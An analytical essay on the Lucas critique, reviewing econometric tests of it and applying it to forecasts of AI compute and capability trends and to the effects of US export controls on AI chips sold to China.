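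Economists have mostly tested the critique by checking whether the coefficients of fitted equations change when policy changes. One common method is to test whether a policy variable is super exogenous in an equation, meaning that the equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates the variable changes.

*Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?* (Farmer, 2002) explains the logic with a small model of money and prices. Suppose the price level depends half on the current money supply and half on the price level people expect next period. If 90% of any rise in the money supply normally lasts into the next period and people have rational expectations, prices rise by 0.91% for each 1% rise in the money supply. If the central bank changes its behaviour so that only 50% lasts, the response falls to 0.67%. A break in the policy rule should therefore come with a break in the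 price equation.

Carlo Favero and David Hendry looked for such a pair of breaks in British data in 1992. According to Farmer, they found a break in the money supply rule. But an equation for the demand for money, which included expected inflation, fitted the whole period without a break. Favero and Hendry concluded that people did not have rational expectations.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and classified the evidence in each. They found almost no evidence for the critique, and many studies that rejected it for particular relationships. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found some apparent support, but none after discounting models with questionable specifications.

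These results are weaker evidence than they appear if the tests rarely detect a real effect. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which policy changes altered behaviour substantially, and the super exogeneity test could not detect this in samples of realistic size. Farmer's alternative explanation was that in some models, several price paths are consistent with rational expectations, and the link between the policy rule and the price equation disappears. The British result could then be correct without ruling out rational expectations.

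Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, started from the puzzle that simple equations predicting US inflation and output from their own past often seemed stable, even though the Federal Reserve had clearly changed how it set interest rates. By one estimate, it raised rates by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997.

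To see how both could be true, Rudebusch simulated economies in which people looked ahead and knew the current policy rule. Each sample had 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one, and the two rules differed about as much as the historical ones had. He ran 5,000 samples for each combination of model and rules, fitted the simple equations to each sample, and tested them for a break at the correct date. Such a test reports a break 5% of the time when there is none. In the cases where people looked ahead, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest rate rose to 45%.

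Rudebusch thought it unlikely that the test was too weak, because such tests had detected breaks in the Federal Reserve's own behaviour and in several other models. He argued that the historical policy shifts were significant, but that shifts of that size changed the coefficients of the fitted equations only a little, so the equations gave similar predictions under either rule. He added that such equations might not be suitable for studying policies outside past experience.

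Rudebusch's experiment also excluded the effect of a change in the central bank's inflation target. Lowering the target lowers average inflation, which changes the constant term in the fitted equation. Rudebusch called this an obvious case of the critique. In Hendry's terms it is a location shift, the kind of change that does most damage to forecasts. The stability Rudebusch found is therefore only in how the variables respond to one another.

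Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, pointed out that the standard tests assume random errors are equally large before and after a policy change, even though the change can alter their size. They simulated a central bank that responded weakly to inflation at first and strongly later, and the typical errors in the output and inflation equations fell by more than half. They repeated the simulation 20,000 times, with 82 quarters before the change and 61 after, and compared the standard test with one that allowed for unequal errors.

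| Simulated change | Output: standard test | Output: corrected test | Inflation: standard test | Inflation: corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong response | 3% | 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Same change, 150 quarters in each period | 3% | 12% | 19% | 78% |
| Strong to stronger response | 6% | 16% | 10% | 23% |

The percentages show how often each test detected the change. The correction helps most with inflation, especially when the early policy is too weak to anchor people's expectations. Even the corrected test usually misses the change in the output equation.

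Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in the output or inflation equations. The corrected test found breaks in both, which they dated to 1983 and 1981, close to a break in the central bank's behaviour in 1980. This is among the better evidence for the critique, although the timing alone does not prove that changed expectations were the cause. The economy may also have had smaller shocks after the early 1980s. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, these could explain why inflation became less volatile, but not why it became less persistent.

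A model that describes people's decisions explicitly is not necessarily more stable than one that doesn't. In *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) tested the critique. According to Rudebusch, they found that a model built around forward-looking behaviour was unstable, while simpler equations based on past values seemed stable.

### Modest interventions

Some policy changes are too ordinary to alter what people expect. In *Modest policy interventions* (2003), Leeper and Zha proposed a way to identify them. People who have seen one change of policy would expect others, so Leeper and Zha assumed that policy switches at random between two regimes. The regime with low money growth lasts 30 years on average, and the one with high money growth lasts 10. People in their model cannot see which regime they are in, so they estimate the probability of each from past money growth.

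A policy action has direct effects, which are those it would have if everyone remained sure that the regime had not changed. It has further effects if it leads people to believe that the regime has changed, and Lucas was concerned with these. A model fitted to a single regime can predict only the direct effects.

Leeper and Zha measure how unusual an action is by dividing its direct effect by the standard deviation of such effects. They call the action modest if the result is well below two. People then have little reason to think that the regime has changed, so the fitted model should predict well. A result near two is a warning, but it does not prove that the model will fail, since mistaking one regime for another makes little difference if the two are similar.

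Persistence matters more than size in this measure. Suppose monthly policy surprises have a standard deviation of one unit and each has the same lasting effect. Over 12 months, their total has a standard deviation of the square root of 12, or about 3.5 units. A single surprise of two units scores 0.6. A surprise of 0.6 units in the same direction every month adds up to 7.2 units and scores 2.1, even though no single surprise is unusually large.

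Leeper and Zha applied the measure to American monetary policy and found that many actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, yet large enough to matter for the economy. Harrison (2014) extended the approach to announcements about future interest rates, where the estimates are again reliable only if the announcement is unlikely to change what people believe about how the central bank sets policy.

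### Using an AI trend line

Anyone forecasting from an AI trend line needs to know whether its level or growth rate is likely to shift before the target date. The cause matters mainly because it helps to estimate the likelihood, size and direction of a shift. For a forecast of a few months, re-estimating the line as new models appear may be enough. Longer forecasts need wider intervals and an explicit allowance for changes in rules and incentives.

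By January 2026, METR's time horizons had risen well above their original trend line. Hendry's results suggest that a forecaster should respond to such errors by moving towards the recent, faster growth before fully understanding its cause. This makes the forecast noisier, since a slope fitted to a few recent models can reflect chance or the choice of tasks.

A trend line that has stayed straight is reasonable evidence that the average growth rate has not shifted much, but weaker evidence that companies still respond to prices, regulations and competitors as they used to. Hendry's test usually missed a large change in responses even with 120 observations, and METR's original trend line used data from only 13 models.

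A trend line can serve only as a baseline for estimating a policy's effect, because a regression on the date has no term for policy. Estimating the effect requires evidence about how companies and investors respond, which similar past policies can provide. Hendry cites a 1978 model of British consumer spending that included adjustments for earlier changes in purchase tax. The same adjustments later predicted the effects of introducing value-added tax and of doubling it in 1979.

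If there are no such precedents, a forecaster can ask, based on Leeper and Zha's measure, whether the policy is within the normal range of past decisions. A small, isolated change to an existing subsidy may be within that range, but a first licensing law for large training runs would not. A long series of small restrictions might also persuade companies that the rules had changed for good.

Hendry recommended keeping forecasting models and policy models separate and then combining their results. For the licensing law, this would mean using the trend to forecast growth without the law, estimating the law's effect from evidence about how companies respond, and adjusting the forecast by that amount.

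## Which parts of an AI trend depend on people's decisions

Writers on AI forecasting rarely cite Lucas. The blog post *Can Transformers Escape the Lucas Critique?*, from AI and other ramblings, cites him, but it is about using AI models to forecast the economy. Others make his argument about AI trends without naming him. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that growth in AI capabilities may be more brittle than people assume, because it may need ever more computing power to continue. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests that much of the growth in computing power may come from spending a rising share of the economy on it, and that rise has to end at some point.

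Looking at causes can also raise a forecast. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do but has led forecasters to expect too little from AI overall. For instance, a 2016 table of AI's main capabilities left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

### The argument step by step

Lucas's argument, applied to AI, is that a trend results from people's decisions, which depend on the policies and returns they expect. When those expectations change, the slope of the trend can change too.

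Epoch AI's estimates of training costs and chip performance imply that about three quarters of the growth in training compute, on a logarithmic scale, comes from companies deciding to spend more.

Expectations matter because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the equipment lasts for years. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have more than twice the capacity of today's largest by January 2028, so Meta is already spending money based on the demand and rules it expects then. If Meta expected a law against very large training runs, it would have a reason to build less before any law passed. In Lucas's tax credit example, what a company bought one year likewise depended on the policy it expected the next.

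Spending plans have changed quickly before. By Epoch AI's measure, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. The surge probably had causes besides higher expected demand, since Nvidia also had a new chip, the H100.

Even so, the slope may not change. Growth in chip sales more than halved after 2023, yet Epoch AI still puts growth in training compute at 5× a year. That figure is an average since 2020 and could hide a recent slowdown. But companies can also keep training runs growing for a while by using a larger share of their chips or training for longer.

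AI trends also depend on far fewer decision-makers than Lucas's examples do. An economy has millions of households, and Muth could assume that their individual errors mostly cancel out. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a change of plan or a mistake at one company can shift the whole trend. A theory of how companies behave on average would not predict such a shift.

### From funding to test scores

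Funding pays for chips, which companies use for training runs and for research that produces better algorithms. Companies then release some of the resulting models, and evaluators test them. Some links in this chain are technical, meaning they depend on how the technology works and would hold whatever people expected. Others are behavioural, meaning they depend on someone's decision rule.

The link from revenue to funding depends on people's decisions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the chain with elasticities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. When their model includes investment, purchases of compute rise one-for-one with output, so a company with 10% more revenue buys 10% more compute. They compare this to Robert Solow's growth model, in which people invest a constant share of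 their income. The simplification is reasonable, but it is also the kind of fixed response that Lucas criticized. A company that expected a licensing law might invest less out of the same revenue, and one that expected a breakthrough might borrow to invest more.

Physics and manufacturing limit what a chip can do, but the measured trend in performance per dollar also depends on which chips companies buy. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending. Better chips also require ever larger investments. According to estimates in the LessWrong comment, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every 4 years and the world economy doubles about every 25. In 2020, the world's annual output was about $85 trillion, and a factory that opened that year cost $17 billion. If both trends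 continued, one factory would cost a full year of world output by about 2080.

Developers choose how large to make a training run, even with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest mainly for experiments. Raising that share to 20% of the same total would double the compute for final runs.

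Once a company has chosen its methods and data, the link from compute to performance is mostly technical. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tested this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The paper estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other tests, then fitted one slope relating the logarithm of the time horizon to the logarithm of compute. This slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each family a different starting level on each test. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, although larger models benefit from more. Adjusting for such choices raised the share explained to 95%.

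Algorithmic progress depends on both technical facts and people's decisions. How fast good ideas become harder to find is technical, but companies decide how many researchers to hire and how many experiments to run. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff numbers at leading AI companies grow 2–3× a year.

If AI systems took over enough of the research, algorithms could improve faster and faster without any growth in staff or compute, and the trend would depend less on funding. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require research productivity to rise at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They roughly estimate that the rise per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they think it has been increasing. They note that political and regulatory constraints could slow the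 use of such systems even if the rise passed 15%.

Companies also decide which models to release. METR's latest update on capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results for public models. If companies kept their best models for internal use, a trend fitted to public models would flatten even though capabilities kept growing.

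Test scores depend on what models can do and on what evaluators choose to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers chose to train such models, but the size of the improvement depended largely on technical factors. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, objects that the models of the time shape the tests. A shared measurement flaw could therefore explain the faster growth in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, in which case the two series do not confirm each other.

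### The choices behind a scaling law

Even a scaling law, which seems to be the most technical link, depends on developers' decisions. No investor or regulator can change how a given network responds to more compute, but each law describes a particular set of choices that developers make and can change. These are the network's design, its training data, and how compute is divided between a larger model and more data.

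Developers changed how they divided compute between model size and data soon after the first scaling laws for language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the two recipes perform about equally well at small scale but diverge as compute grows. By 2023, switching to the newer recipe made training 3.7 times as efficient, assuming developers had actually followed the older one. Networks still responded to compute and data as before, but developers got better results from the same amount of compute.

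Developers changed their recipe in this case because they had learned something new about the technology, so it was not an example of the Lucas critique. But a policy could have a similar effect. If a court ruling barred developers from training on some of the best text, they would have to use a different mix of data, and a scaling law fitted to the old mix might no longer describe their models.

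Data may matter more than model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the gains from better models and better data. One starting point was OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. By 2025, developers could use UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection from across the internet, filtered by software that predicts which text will improve a model. The gains from data were larger, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

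A trend in prediction error over time depends on even more choices, including how much compute companies buy and when they use it. OpenAI recently published the prediction error of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, measured before any later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The error, expressed as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

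In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that events at OpenAI explain most of the change. On this account, the company failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and used the computing power it had built up. The user doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the leading explanation. If it is right, the relationship between compute and error may have stayed much the same while the trend over time became seven times steeper.

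### Four ways a trend can break

Suppose the measured growth of training compute falls from 5× to 2.2× a year, which halves the slope on a logarithmic plot. Four kinds of break could cause this drop.

| Kind of break | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changed decision rule | Companies expect a licensing law and stop raising the share of revenue they spend on training | How performance depends on compute |
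| Changed input, same responses | Revenue grows more slowly, and companies follow their usual spending rule | How spending depends on revenue |
| Changed measurement | Companies put more and more compute into a stage of training that the estimate leaves out | The growth of all training compute |
| Technical limit | Companies want to train larger models but cannot build data centres fast enough | How much companies would like to spend |

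Lucas was concerned with changes in the rules people use to make decisions. If the rule stays the same and only an input such as revenue changes, a model that relates spending to revenue still works, but a trend line fitted to spending over time fails. A forecaster with data on spending and revenue can check whether their usual relationship has held.

A change in measurement can alter a trend without any change in AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an example of a series of models that becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, an older kind of network. Compared with a standard transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

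Part of a system can reach its technical limits long before the whole does. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these programs are already 50% efficient, further work can at most double their speed. Overall progress then slows unless researchers find gains elsewhere.

A break in one trend can also cause a break in another. If a technical limit made larger models disappointing, investors would expect lower returns and might change how much they invest for a given level of revenue.

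### A toy example

Suppose training compute grows 5× a year (0.70 orders of magnitude) and algorithms become 3× as efficient each year (0.48 orders of magnitude). Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows about 15× a year (1.18 orders of magnitude). Now suppose a new policy halves the growth of training compute to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows three ways algorithmic progress might respond. The numbers are illustrative.

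| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Total | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 | about 15× | about 3,400× |
| Policy, algorithms unaffected | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.83 | about 7× | about 300× |
| Policy, companies shift effort to algorithms | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 | about 9× | about 700× |
| Policy, algorithmic progress halves too | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.59 | about 4× | about 60× |

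Over three years, the policy reduces effective compute by a factor of about 11 if algorithmic progress is unaffected. The factor is about 5 if companies shift their effort to algorithms, and nearly 60 if algorithmic progress halves. Past growth rates cannot show which of these will happen, because they come from a period without the policy.

Simple forecasts usually assume that a change in investment wouldn't affect how fast algorithms improve. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, and round the result down to 10×. They then assume that if investment stopped growing, hardware would still improve 1.5× a year and algorithms for running models would also improve 3× a year, so the computing cost of a given task would still fall at least fourfold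 each year.

Companies may shift effort instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt limits based partly on their models' prediction error after pre-training. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic is concerned that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time before crossing a limit to find better training methods.

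The potential gains are large. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same prediction error after pre-training but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's objection is close to Lucas's argument. The relationship between prediction error and capability might look fairly stable in past data, but a limit on one of them would give companies a reason to change that relationship.

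Algorithmic progress could also slow if compute growth slows, because researchers need compute for experiments. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that the two slow in proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that some improvements look unimpressive until someone tries them at large scale, so with less compute, researchers might never discover them.

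Research staff could soften the effect. If staff and compute each account for half of algorithmic progress, and only compute slows, algorithms would improve by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year and the total would be 0.71. It is unclear how well researchers can substitute for compute. One attempt to estimate this produced inconclusive findings, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

The example also assumes that a better algorithm raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale, so the two growth rates can be added. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption in its main estimates but acknowledges that the gains may depend on scale. If the gains are larger at larger scales, slower growth in compute would reduce the benefit of new algorithms even if researchers discovered as many of them.

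The 3× starting rate is uncertain too. Several estimates fall between 3× and 4× a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, argues that they measure different things. With Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the total before the policy would be 1.70 orders of magnitude. It would fall to 1.35 if algorithmic progress were unaffected and to 0.85 if algorithmic progress halved. The gap between those two cases is about twice the gap in the table, so a forecast depends more on how companies respond when algorithms improve faster.

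## Export controls on AI chips

US export controls on AI chips are the clearest test so far of whether AI trends change with policy. The US government changed the rules for companies in one country, and researchers have data on those companies and their foreign competitors from before and after the change.

### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The United States restricted China's access to chipmaking technology before it restricted AI chips. In 2018 it began urging the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the controls to AI chips above set limits on processing power and the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia, the main American supplier, got below the second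 limit without designing a new chip. Allen testified to Congress that it blew fuses on its A100 chips, which slowed their connections but not their processing. China could legally buy the modified chip, the A800, and later the H800, a similar version of the newer H100.

The department closed this gap in October 2023, and Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. New controls took effect in December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips need. In April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

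The department then began to loosen its controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system it had issued in January. In July it let H20 sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to restart China's exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. The formal rule followed in January 2026.

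This time the Chinese government blocked the sales. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20, apparently to promote domestic chips. In January 2026 Beijing ordered a block on H200 imports, and officials told companies not to buy the chips unless they had to. Kumar and Sahu report in *From Chips to LLMs* that Lutnick confirmed on 22 April that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China.

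The latest rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

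The US government loosened its controls three times between May and December 2025, then tightened them within a year. Morrison Foerster still sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". A Chinese company that shared this view in early 2026 would have kept preparing for shortages even as the rules got looser. The regime that affects its decisions is the pattern of policy it expects, which may have changed less often than the rules did.

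### Epoch AI's search for a break

If the controls slowed the growth of China's training compute, the trend should bend after October 2022. Epoch AI looked for such a bend by comparing Chinese language models with those from elsewhere, using its database as of 7 January 2025.

The researchers counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in China. They started with 2,233 models whose date and training compute they knew or could estimate, of which 485 were Chinese. From each group they kept the models that ranked among the ten largest when released, then narrowed these to language and multimodal models released since 2018. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

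For each group, they regressed the logarithm of training compute on publication date. They fitted a single straight line and lines with one breakpoint, where the slope could change and the level could also jump upward. They tested every month that left at least ten models in each segment as the breakpoint.

A line with a breakpoint always fits at least as well as a straight one, even if the extra bend only captures noise. The researchers therefore used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes complexity. Its usual form for a regression is

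$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared errors and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters. The lowest value wins. With 49 models, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it reduces the squared errors by about 8%. If two shapes scored within 2 points of each other, the researchers chose the one that better predicted models left out of the fit, or the simpler one if the two predicted about equally well.

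In the preferred fit, training compute for Chinese models grew 2.9× a year after a breakpoint in October 2021. A single straight line, with growth of 4.8× a year, fit the other models best. The table compares these fits with two alternatives that Epoch AI reported. The last column shows how much the gap in compute would widen over four years if both growth rates continued.

| Method | Break in the Chinese trend | Later growth, China | Later growth, elsewhere | Gap widens in four years by |
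|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | October 2021 | 2.9× | 4.8× | 7.5× |
| Lowest BIC, no other criteria | April 2021, with an upward jump | 3.5× | 4.3× | 2.3× |
| Only the largest model at any time | Growth measured from late 2021 | 3.1× | 4.2× | 3.4× |

All three methods find slower growth in China, but the size of the difference and the shape of the trend elsewhere both depend heavily on the method. That trend has a break in December 2019 if the fit is chosen by lowest BIC alone, and also has one in late 2019 if segments can contain as few as five models.

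The timing of the slowdown counts against the claim that the chip controls caused it. The main fit puts the break in October 2021, a year before the first controls, and the alternative fit puts it six months earlier. Any effect of the controls should also appear with a delay, because companies kept the chips they already owned and a model comes out months after its training begins.

Companies could have reacted in advance, as Lucas's argument allows, but a company that expects a ban on chip sales has a reason to buy more chips beforehand, which would tend to raise training compute at first. Earlier US restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei are another possible cause, but they probably had little direct effect on training because Chinese developers mostly used other chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that developers had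 used Western hardware for over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

Money may explain part of the difference. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that both export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese developers' computing power. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that bans on advanced chips were. That may be true of DeepSeek but not of other Chinese developers.

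Still, the controls could have kept growth slow after something else had slowed it. Epoch AI's method cannot rule this out, because it allows only one break in each group. If Chinese growth slowed again in 2023, the fit would average the periods before and after into the 2.9× rate. The method also excludes downward jumps, which the researchers considered implausible for the largest models. The data are a snapshot from January 2025, so they include no models trained under the later rules. Most importantly, nobody knows how fast Chinese compute would have grown without controls once ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was for language models.

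### The gap in capability

American companies have developed every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Using data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145 in November 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o3 scored 147.

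The latest figures are similar. On 12 November 2026 a group of US senators cited estimates of a six-to-nine-month lag, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford report finding that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026. A gap in scores does not measure a lag in months, and it can shrink simply because the best models approach a test's maximum score.

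The gaps in compute and capability can both be measured in months. On Epoch AI's preferred trends, Chinese developers in January 2025 needed two more years, at their growth rate of 2.9× a year, to reach the training compute that others already had, which is a gap of about 8×. The other developers' compute had grown about 8× in the previous 16 months, so China was about 16 months behind in compute, more than twice its average lag in capability.

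If both trends continued, the lag in compute would grow by about four months each year. If capability depended on compute alone, the capability lag would have grown by about a year between 2023 and late 2026. An increase that large should be visible even in a series that ranges from four to 14 months, but there is no sign of it in the latest estimates. With the growth rates from the lowest-BIC fit, however, the lag would have grown by only five or six months, which would be much harder to detect.

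Individual models also show how loosely the two are related. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 16 times as high. GPT-5 came out three months earlier and scored 150.

The controls have so far mattered little for forecasts of the world's best models. But someone forecasting Chinese models in 2022 would have needed to predict how Chinese companies would respond to them.

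### Stockpiling, smuggling and renting

Chinese companies bought chips and components before new export controls blocked the sales. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that slow updates to the rules made this possible. According to Kumar and Sahu, DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, mainly on H800 chips that it had stockpiled before the rules tightened. Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies also bought more than 10 million units of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips.

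Stockpiling depends on expectations about future rules. A company that expects chip sales to stay legal has no reason to buy chips before it needs them. Repeated warnings of tighter controls can therefore raise imports for a while, just as the temporary tax credit in Lucas's example led companies to buy equipment before the credit ended. A trend fitted to imports from those months would overstate later growth.

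Smuggling responds more to current rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports, which cover chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the amount each sells. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be from 10% to 80%.

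The median estimate of smuggled AI chips for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, three times the figure for 2024. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to changes in the controls. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban was in force. Smugglers can profit from a single shipment without knowing what the law will be in two years, although a large network takes time to build.

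Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains that a company that couldn't legally buy an Nvidia chip could still use one over the internet if the chip was in a data centre outside China. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. Chinese companies could buy chips for use abroad less freely. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

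Customers can rent computing power for a few months, but a data centre's owner needs years of income to recover its cost, so the supply depended on owners expecting the arrangement to last. The Commerce Department encouraged that expectation by leaving the Diffusion Rule unenforced, which let billions of dollars' worth of chips flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The new rule is likely to discourage investment in these data centres even if some operators get licences, because they now know that the rules can change with 90 days' notice.

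Rented computing power also makes China's input trend harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, and it counts chips by who owns them, not who rents them. Epoch AI also estimates, from customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of all AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. China's developers may have had access to considerably more computing power than either figure suggests.

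### Efficiency and domestic chips

Chinese developers also learned to do more with the chips they had, using several methods that Chan describes. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each word or part of a word. DeepSeek developed a more efficient way for a model to relate different parts of a text to each other, which other Chinese companies adopted. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to work with low-precision numbers, which need less memory. DeepSeek reported training a model at about the level of GPT-4 for just $5.6 million.

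American companies use many of the same methods, so some of this efficiency work would have happened without controls. Chan argues that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese companies, largely out of necessity. A more efficient model is cheaper to run on any chip, whether or not the controls last, so a company unsure about future policy has a good reason to start with efficiency.

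Another method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed some to Chinese companies. Chan thinks these campaigns are a serious problem but can't fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese researchers have published real innovations.

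Developing domestic chips depends most on the expectation that controls will last. Suppose a company would have to spend $100 million to rewrite its software for Huawei chips, and that this would save it $40 million for every year in which it can't buy from Nvidia. If the controls have a 50% chance of ending each year, they last two years on average, so the expected saving is $80 million and the company should wait. If the same controls have only a 20% chance of ending each year, they last five years on average, and the expected saving rises to $200 million, which justifies switching.

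China's government seems to have concluded that the controls would last. Chan says the October 2022 and 2023 controls, together with earlier ones, led it to prioritize self-sufficiency in chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but domestic chips made up 41% of it in 2025. China's block on the H200 strengthens this response, because even if the US relaxes its rules, Chinese companies may not be allowed to buy the chips.

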